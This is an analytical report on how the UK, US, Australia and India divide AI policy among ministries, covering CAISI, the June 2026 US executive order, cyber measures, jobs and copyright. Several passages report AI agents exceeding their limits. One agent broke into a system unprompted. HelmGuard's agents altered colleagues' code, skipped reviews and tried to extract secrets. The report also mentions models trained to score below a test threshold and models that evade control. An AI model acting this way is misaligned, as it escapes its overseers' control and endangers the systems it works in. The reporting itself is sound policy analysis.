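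Three secretaries of state now share her former responsibilities: Haigh at the Cabinet Office, Reynolds at the business department and Lisa Nandy at the culture department. Nandy's digital minister is Ian Murray. Narayan, who is responsible for AI, works in two of the three departments. The science committee will continue, but it no longer has a single department to oversee. Its chair had to write to all three secretaries of state to find out who was responsible for what. In September Onwurah wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, who had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a state research funder. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict of interest.

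The business committee has also sought to scrutinise AI policy. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Reynolds on 22 July to ask about his department's new remit and budget, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), and the committee later tried to question UK AISI's director. Burnham answers to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, but he first appeared before it more than four months after taking office.

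If a chatbot on a government website gave a child dangerous advice, Nandy would answer for online safety and, if the government's digital service had built the website, for that service too. Narayan or Haigh would answer for the policy of using AI in public services and, if UK AISI had tested the underlying model, for UK AISI. Until July, an MP could have questioned Kendall about all of this.

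## Who is in charge of AI in the United States government?

The United States has no AI ministry, and no member of its cabinet is responsible for as much of AI policy as Liz Kendall was at DSIT. Federal agencies mostly rely on powers that Congress gave them for other purposes, such as controlling exports or protecting consumers. The president's advisers compete to influence how the agencies use those powers.

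### The main bodies

Several of those advisers work in the White House. Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on AI, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, coordinates cyber security policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Donald Trump's first "AI czar" and was still an influential adviser in mid-2026.

Outside the White House, the Commerce Department has the widest range of work on AI. It contains NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, and the bureau that controls exports. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps protect civilian ones. The Treasury is responsible for the stability of the financial system, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law.

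| Body | Main work on AI | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president | None |
| National cyber director | Coordinates cyber security policy | None |
| CAISI, in Commerce | Tests models; drafts guidance and voluntary standards | None |
| Export control bureau, in Commerce | Controls foreign access to sensitive technology | Can block foreign access to a model |
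| NSA, in the Pentagon | Decides which models qualify for early government review | None under the June 2026 order |
| CISA, in Homeland Security | Issues security directives to civilian agencies; helps critical services | None under the June 2026 order |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | None under the June 2026 order |
| FTC | Enforces consumer protection and competition law | Can investigate and sue |

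In June 2026 these formal roles mattered less than access to the president. Commerce formally imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to Trump, including Sacks, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, apparently had less influence than some of them. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but this seems to have had little effect on what happened. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

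### How CAISI lost its first name, and then its second

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order by President Joe Biden. Its focus narrowed almost immediately. Oduro (2025) recalls in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that NIST's first workshop for the institute proposed a working group on society and technology, which then became a group on safety and security. Oduro had wanted all the working groups to consider problems such as discrimination.

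Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations" had held innovators back. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the tasks in its new mandate:

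- help companies develop voluntary security standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators
- lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security
- assess American and foreign AI systems, including for hidden "backdoors" in foreign ones

Lutnick also wanted CAISI to defend American companies against what he considered burdensome foreign regulation. This gave a testing body some responsibility for promoting the products it tests. The mandate left open who would lead the classified evaluations, which became the main dispute a year later.

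*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI's agreements with companies allowed testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies could join through the TRAINS Taskforce.

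CAISI did this with very little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while other reports put it at eight times. Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI would benefit from more money to recruit experts.

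The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become the centre's acting director. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

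On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, except in statutory documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name, though most people still know it as CAISI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others hope that being closer to Trump will bring the centre more attention and money.

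### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. It asks developers to show the government certain models early. The request applies to a "covered frontier model", which the order defines only by "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that gave expert help with biological weapons would not qualify unless it was also very good at hacking.

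The order describes a voluntary procedure with four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA director decides, using a classified benchmark and a classified threshold. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
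4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get the model early.

The 30-day period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. This is an improvement on a rule that covers only public launches, which would have missed the first version of Mythos. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a single day and still be within the framework.

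The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for designing the procedure. They must consult Commerce, through NIST, but NIST is not among those the NSA director must consult about whether a model is covered. The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had been testing unreleased models for the government. Some officials complained that the order assigned CAISI's job to a new group, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued the same week, is addressed to 15 officials, including the heads of the CIA and the FBI, but not to the commerce secretary.

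The June order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Powerful models can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may waste time looking for the same flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the searching, confirm which flaws are real and decide which need repair first. CISA was short of staff, though it might have seemed the natural leader. Bessent had also taken a close interest and had brought AI companies together with the largest banks.

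The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This prevents officials from citing the section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not bind Congress or limit powers that agencies have under other laws. Within two weeks the administration had used export controls to ban foreigners from using Fable, as the Brennan Center (2026) describes. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the clause too broadly, as ruling out a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

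### The 90-day draft

An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump abandoned that draft in May. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also mentions an earlier, unsigned version that would have made the vetting mandatory.

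Bessent gave a different account the day after Trump signed the order, telling senators that the only change from a previous draft was a cut in the clearinghouse deadline from 90 days to 30. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the order a "watered-down" version of one he had seen, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Warner said the draft he saw had been stronger than "strictly voluntary" on the industry's cooperation. Bessent and Warner may have read different drafts, but Bessent's account doesn't explain the longer review period that Politico reported.

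The 90-day review was most likely dropped because it would have delayed releases too much. Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever did it. At the pace UK AISI had measured, a model held back for three months could have fallen well behind its competitors before its release. This objection is weaker against a 30-day review, and weaker still against one that companies may decline.

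### What the agencies have delivered

The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. Engineers from government and industry sort the vulnerabilities and work on repairs, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Much of the work concerns open-source software, which almost everyone uses but volunteers often maintain without the time or money to secure it. The White House would not name the companies taking part.

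According to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, the government said that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting reports from several industries and helping to distribute repairs. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that outside experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide which repairs to make first. That help would be useful to a rural hospital with one technician and a list of several hundred flaws.

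The framework for early access was due on 1 August. An official said that month that the administration had finished it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House decided to keep it secret. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had reason to ask the second question because UK AISI's access to new models was interrupted in September.

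The administration was already influencing releases without the framework. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The same day, Commerce cleared Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small approved group, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models and a two-week restriction on OpenAI's, neither under published criteria.

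The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The events of June lend some support to this, because a company that refuses early access knows Commerce can restrict its model by other means. But under a real licensing law, a developer would know what it had to prove and could usually appeal.

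### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, five days after AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, who had been director of national intelligence only since August. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) also calls him the new AI czar. Clayton's background is in finance and law. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

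Trump's announcement names three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring

The force reports to Trump and Wiles. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will represent the government in dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Within 120 days it must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

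According to Townhall, the force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and other failures, and recommend how they could respond better, including with powers they already have. Australia's Rapid Review was looking at much the same problem that month. To be useful, the American recommendations would need to identify one office that companies must call and the agencies that office must tell.

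The choice of leaders is puzzling. None comes from Commerce, which contains CAISI and controls exports, or from the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle. Kratsios and Cairncross are not among them either. Michael, who is one of the leaders, had contradicted Lutnick over Anthropic a month earlier. If the force takes up that dispute, only Michael's side will be represented among its leaders.

The force seems to have no power of its own to overrule a department. Its authority depends on Trump and Wiles, who can settle a dispute when they choose to. Their rulings could take the government to arbitration, the sixth level of Metcalfe's scale, but agencies still seem to have trouble with lower levels. By 8 November the White House had said that Trump had formally established the force. It also said he had commissioned his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on AI's risks, so two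 groups are now preparing advice for him on the subject.

### Standards agency or spy agency?

Intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating models well before Clayton's appointment, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. They gained one in June. After Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. Earlier, the administration had CAISI take down an announcement about its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models for use inside government.

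The most obvious consequence is secrecy. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue under security agencies. Some details should stay private, because attackers could use them to choose the best model for a task, and developers who know the benchmark could train a model to score below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tests for errors, and keeps organizations such as banks from preparing for the dangers that testers find.

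De Mooy suggests a sensible compromise in which officials could publish the capabilities that trigger a review but keep the test questions secret. For decades, the American government published technical limits in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. This would be harder with AI because a capability is less exact than the length of a key, but developers would at least know roughly when to expect a review.

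CAISI can still publish advice on how to test models, though it stopped publishing the results of its own tests. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments, until 22 February, on the centre's draft guidance. "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from a model's help.

The effect on expertise depends on the risk. The NSA's staff break into well-defended foreign networks, so they can judge better than almost anyone whether a model's attack would work on a real target. They also know which weaknesses foreign governments are already exploiting. Their experience with models that deceive their developers or escape control is less obvious. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, and Transformer reports that many people consider the centre's technical staff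 among the best in Washington. If the NSA's cyber benchmark becomes the only test that senior officials take seriously, they may hear too little about the other dangers.

It is harder to predict whether developers will trust the agencies that test their models. CAISI, which tests unreleased models, is mainly a measurement agency. The NSA has an interest in using the same models for espionage, and it may prefer to keep a newly discovered flaw in foreign software secret. The June order calls for rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, but companies may still worry that security officials will call a model risky and delay its release. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's powers and give it more resources, a position that may have been partly self-interested, since CAISI cannot block a release.

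Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against firms in conflict with the administration. CAISI's civilian status gave it little protection from politics. The White House removed Burns while CAISI was reporting to Commerce in the normal way, apparently because of the administration's feud with Anthropic.

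Britain has combined the two kinds of body fairly well. UK AISI is a civilian institute with close ties to the intelligence agencies, yet it published its first Mythos results promptly. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately. The United States could give the NSA the cyber tests that require secret information and have CAISI run the other tests and publish a summary of all of them. The agreements CAISI signed in May already allowed for classified work with other agencies.

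### What only Congress can do

An executive order instructs the president's own officials. It can tell them how to use powers they already have, as Commerce used its power over exports, but it cannot create a general duty for developers to submit their models. The president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not provided, and the June order is "subject to the availability of appropriations". The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue for breach of the order's 30-day limit.

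A later president can also cancel the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. CAISI survived that cancellation, probably because it was part of an established agency and Congress kept funding it, but its name, director and right to publish have been less stable than its budget.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to write CAISI into law. He thinks it unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced his bill in June. The bill would allow CAISI $20 million a year, though Obernolte believes the centre needs closer to $100 million.

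A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a stable job, but it would not guarantee that anyone in the White House listened to its staff. South Korea's AI committee had a statute and still went months without a full-time leader. To give CAISI real authority, Congress would have to specify what information developers must provide, who must receive CAISI's findings and which findings it must publish.

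Congress can also ask questions without passing a law. In August it began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing safety reports on particular models. Three months later the centre still had no permanent director, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it.

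## Which ministries decide on security, jobs and copyright?

Most ministries got their powers before modern AI existed, so a new problem usually goes to whichever minister already has laws and staff for something similar. How well this works depends on the subject. On security, ministries broadly want the same thing and mainly have to agree who does what. On jobs, several ministries each control one remedy, and none has much reason to act first. Copyright is the most divisive of the three, because developers want to use creators' work for free, creators want to charge for it, and each side has a ministry that represents it.

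### Measuring attacks and stopping them

A safety institute and a cyber agency can study the same model for different purposes. UK AISI measures what the model can do on a practice network. The NCSC defends real networks, so it needs to know which ones run old software, who is attacking them and how quickly their owners can repair them. A water company can't use a test score to decide which server to fix first, and staff who deal with attacks every day have little time to work out what next year's models will be able to do.

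Ministers connect the two jobs when they turn test results into advice. In May 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used UK AISI's research on Mythos and GPT-5.5 to urge businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge (*Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences as UK cyber industry*). Firms that sign promise to take ordinary precautions that they would need against any attacker: making cyber security a board responsibility, joining the NCSC's free early warning service and requiring a basic security certificate from their suppliers.

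Two ministers divided the campaign, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government on national cyber defence*. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, wrote to the heads of more than 180 companies about the pledge. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, asked AI developers to help the government build systems that could find and repair weaknesses by themselves.

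When an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to, the response requires expertise in both network security and AI models. Network defenders can find out how the agent got in and shut it out, but they may not be able to explain why the model ignored its limits or predict whether other copies will do the same. Australian officials dealt competently with the flaw in the Medicare portal but took days to tell the institute that could have studied the agent.

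Much of the cyber defence expertise in Britain, Australia and the United States belongs to signals intelligence agencies, which answer to different ministers from those who write AI policy. Someone therefore has to share findings between the agencies and the policy ministries. The United States gave part of this job to its Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

### Britain's measures of October 2026

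On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced measures against AI-enabled attacks and rogue agents. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), his statement to Parliament, and reporting by Infosecurity Magazine show how the government divided the work.

| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Narayan, AI minister | Announced the measures; shares the lead on finding weaknesses in government systems |
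| Lloyd, cyber minister, in the culture department | Shares that lead; her department is responsible for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| Jarvis, security minister | Shares that lead; runs a cross-government programme against cyberattacks and will present the National Cyber Action Plan |
| Government Cyber Unit | Tries out frontier AI on departments' own security problems |
| NCSC | Plans the response to serious incidents involving agents, with the culture department and UK AISI |
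| UK AISI | Tests new models before release; contributes to the incident plans |

The search for weaknesses was the most advanced of the measures. In two pilots, the Government Cyber Unit and its partners had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code belonging to 18 departments. The total doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. The time departments take to fix a known weakness is a better sign of progress. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut it from 50 days to eight. The government announced an urgent extension of the programme.

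UK AISI resumed testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with developers and the US government. The United States had interrupted this work. The institute did not help repair departments' code, which makes sense because it knows more about AI models than about the government's old software.

Plans for incidents involving agents were at an earlier stage. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The NCSC, the culture department and UK AISI had only begun to work out who should do what. They will also have to decide how the new National Agentic Security Unit fits into that division of responsibilities.

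Three ministers can share the lead well while they agree. If they disagree about whose systems to repair first, the dispute has to go to Burnham or his new cabinet committee. The delay to the National Cyber Action Plan suggests that joint work can also be slow. In April the Cabinet Office promised the plan for the summer, and in October Narayan still described it as upcoming, though the government changed in between.

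Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, thought the package contained few firm commitments. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, she pointed out that it gave no regulator a new power, set no timetable and placed no obligation on developers. The search for weaknesses needed none of these because the government was repairing its own systems, so her criticism applies mainly to the measures that depended on companies. The government answered it with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

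### The bill and its AI clause

Britain has had cyber security rules for services such as energy, water, transport and health since 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' computers, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains that these organisations would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a report within 72. Regulators could impose fines linked to turnover, and ministers could order specific precautions when a cyber threat endangered national security.

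The bill keeps Britain's system of having each regulator enforce the rules in its own sector, so Ofcom, for example, would oversee data centres. After the breakup of DSIT, the bill moved to the culture department and the government proposed 64 amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Birt, a member of the House of Lords, wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience, partly because the bill covers only 12 sectors and leaves out much of the economy. The government rejected the idea.

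The government also resisted a "kill switch" proposed by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, which would have let the state intervene when a model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the government's reply that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Ministers had been considering a milder measure. Howse (2026) reported in September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra AI controls*, that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

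On 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled an AI clause. The clause is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After consulting industry, ministers would set detailed rules in secondary legislation, which they draft under powers in an act.

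Commentators have read the clause very differently because so much depends on those later rules. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refused. A developer could come under the bill just because a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

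Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The gap between Britain and the EU somewhat supports her worry about regulation. But Britain had no general AI law, so other rules or commercial choices probably account for much of its 7%.

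Miller has the opposite complaint. His company, HelmGuard, monitored its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped reviews and, in one case, tried to obtain secrets from live systems. HelmGuard's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident to report. Under the bill, companies would report such near misses voluntarily, if at all. Reports of near misses are probably the most useful information a government could collect, because they show what agents attempt before anyone gets hurt. But requiring them would achieve little at a company that doesn't monitor its agents.

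The move to the centre visibly affected security policy. Narayan could announce work by the culture department, the NCSC and UK AISI together, and the AI clause followed within a week. The drawback of this speed was that Parliament had to consider a potentially broad power late in the bill's passage and with little explanation.

### Jobs: several ministries, one labour market

Suppose an accountancy firm stops hiring graduates because software now does their work. A labour ministry can support the graduates while they look for other work, or subsidise a placement. An education ministry can change what students learn, but the first students to benefit may not start work for several years. A treasury decides whether to fund either, and its taxes affect how much a new employee costs compared with software. None of these ministries could normally make the firm hire anyone.

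Ministries may also want different things. Treasuries tend to favour rapid adoption, because higher productivity brings in revenue. Rachel Reeves, then Britain's chancellor, said in June 2026 that she wanted the country to adopt AI faster than any other in the G7. In *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, she cited an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expects about 0.2 points a year in the medium term.

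In March a Treasury minister, Dan Tomlinson, said that great economic changes had altered the types of jobs people do without causing losses "overall". In his example, reported in LBC's *Minister plays down job losses as Chancellor prepares to commit to AI drive*, a company hires six or seven people instead of ten, and the others can take up new opportunities elsewhere. That may well be true of the whole economy over several years, but in the months before those opportunities appear, a labour ministry has to deal with the people who were not hired.

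#### What Britain measures

Reeves announced an AI Economics Institute that same month to monitor AI's effects on productivity and jobs (LBC, *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to ‘come to the UK’ as she unveils new institute*). In the October Budget, her successor, John Healey, gave it an additional £23 million over three years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also mentions £10 million a year for this work, which presumably includes money the institute already had.

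The institute's chair, the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, wants to link confidential data from companies and AI developers with the government's tax records and business register. Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records* explains how these sources complement each other. Developers know how people use their products but not what happens to those people's jobs. Tax records would add who has left a payroll and what they earn next, though they don't show whether AI was involved. The combined data would let researchers compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that did not.

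Companies share this information voluntarily. Johnson said that Anthropic and OpenAI had not refused any request yet. That is encouraging, but companies may find it easier to agree before the institute has published anything awkward for them. The government modelled the institute on UK AISI, and it has a similar limitation. It can measure job losses but cannot pay for retraining or change a tax.

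The Department for Work and Pensions seems to measure less, although it can do more about job losses. In *Labour Market* (Fookes and Western, 2026), the MP Catherine Fookes asked in November how the department was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. The minister Andrew Western replied that the government was actively monitoring them. He pointed to the AI Economics Institute, the AI Taskforce and several training schemes, but gave no figures for either kind of job.

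Every adult in Britain can take free AI training, the government aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, and a programme called TechFirst is meant to support more than 400,000 young people. It is not clear who would change these schemes if the institute found, say, that short courses did not help unemployed graduates. Western's answer named one body to study the labour market and others to act, but did not describe how findings would pass between them.

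#### The United States and Australia

The American government has good statistics but a similar gap between measuring and acting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs and wages, and the Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to study these data and advise on policy. It also told the department to use available money to retrain people who lose jobs to AI. Anything larger needs funds from Congress. None of the four leaders Trump named for the Super Intelligence Force comes from the Department of Labor.

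Jobs and Skills Australia, a statutory body, studies the labour market and advises the government on training. It can recommend courses but has no power to fund them. Its report *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) found that generative AI was more likely to change how people do their jobs than to replace them.

In July 2026 Albanese backed the more hopeful view, saying Australia "should not treat AI as a threat to good jobs". He cited a recent government report which found that AI was not causing mass layoffs. Sue Keay of the University of New South Wales welcomed the message but told Information Age that she kept hearing worries about companies hiring fewer graduates.

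Both could be right, because a company can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. A count of layoffs would miss that change, as well as many freelancers, who lose commissions rather than jobs.

Research on Britain's creative industries is much less encouraging. After interviewing 19 representatives of industry bodies, Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge said in December that these industries were losing jobs to AI. In her earlier survey of British novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). This evidence covers people whom ordinary employment figures overlook, but they have a strong interest in the outcome, and novelists' expectations don't measure actual losses. The Australian and British findings cover different workers and don't contradict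 each other, which is one reason ministers can usually find a study that supports their position.

Central offices have changed little here. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on the day of the security measures, Narayan (2026) promised that the government would never leave working people to bear the cost of AI. He is now responsible for keeping that promise, but other ministers control the money and the programmes. India's inter-ministerial group has the most direct way to use evidence about jobs, through its plan to defer some uses of AI.

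### Copyright: who speaks for whom?

A developer has to copy enormous numbers of books, articles, pictures and recordings to train a model. If the law requires permission, creators can refuse or charge a fee, but a text and data mining exception lets the developer copy without asking. Technology and industry ministries often favour an exception because they want companies to train models in their country, while culture ministries usually represent creators. In some countries a justice ministry also takes part, because it administers copyright law and is responsible for changes to property rights.

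In 2019 the EU tried a compromise, a broad exception that lets anyone mine works unless the owner has opted out. The European Commission acknowledged in a consultation that ran until 3 November 2026 that owners who opt out have trouble enforcing that choice and getting paid. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists possible remedies, including a central register of opt-outs and a duty on developers to disclose the automated programs they use to collect material.

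Australia, Britain, India and the United States have each handled the dispute differently.

| Country | Body responsible for copyright | Position | What the centre changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Attorney-General's Department | No exception; payment system undecided | Promised creators control in a new AI law |
| Britain | Intellectual Property Office, under the business department | No preferred option since March 2026 | Called a summit, after a reorganisation that spread the subject over three departments |
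| India | Industry promotion department, in the commerce ministry | Expert committee proposed a compulsory licence in 2025 | No visible change |
| United States | Copyright Office, in the Library of Congress | Courts decide case by case | Replaced officials; could not change the law |

#### Australia

In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic reform, raised the possibility of a copyright exception and made the economic case for it. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, who administered copyright law, ruled it out that October after creators protested. She asked representatives of both sides to consider a paid licensing scheme, among other options.

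AI companies kept asking for changes, though one seems to have shifted its position. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that Anthropic was said to be offering a pool of money for content, if there was a simple way to make overall deals with owners. If so, firmly refusing the changes may have moved the argument from whether developers should pay to how they should pay.

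Albanese repeated the refusal in July 2026 alongside his promise to artists, which made one minister's position a commitment by the whole government. He did not explain how an artist would price one song among millions, or how Australia would collect money from a company that trained its model overseas. The Office of AI, which is also trying to attract developers, must now help answer these questions.

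#### Britain

The British government initially sided with AI developers. In December 2024 it consulted on a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, as its preferred option. The creative industries objected strongly, and peers supported them by trying to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to require disclosure of training data. The two Houses of Parliament sent the bill back and forth five times, which Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026) describes as one of the longest such exchanges this century. The Act passed in 2025 without the disclosure duty, but it required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

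By then, 88% of the 10,112 responses to the consultation's online survey had supported requiring developers to obtain licences in all cases, and only 3% had supported the opt-out, the government's preferred option. Respondents chose to take part and creators had organised well, so the results do not represent public opinion, but they did show ministers how few allies they had. In its report, published on 18 March 2026, the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out.

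The report concluded that several stages of building an AI model would probably infringe copyright if a developer carried them out in Britain without permission. Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) explains why this conclusion is of limited help to creators. The largest developers mostly train their models in other countries, and it is uncertain whether bringing such a model into Britain infringes copyright. The Court of Appeal is not expected to rule on that question, in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI, until 2027. The ministries spent years arguing about an exception for training in Britain, though how to treat models trained abroad may have been the more important question.

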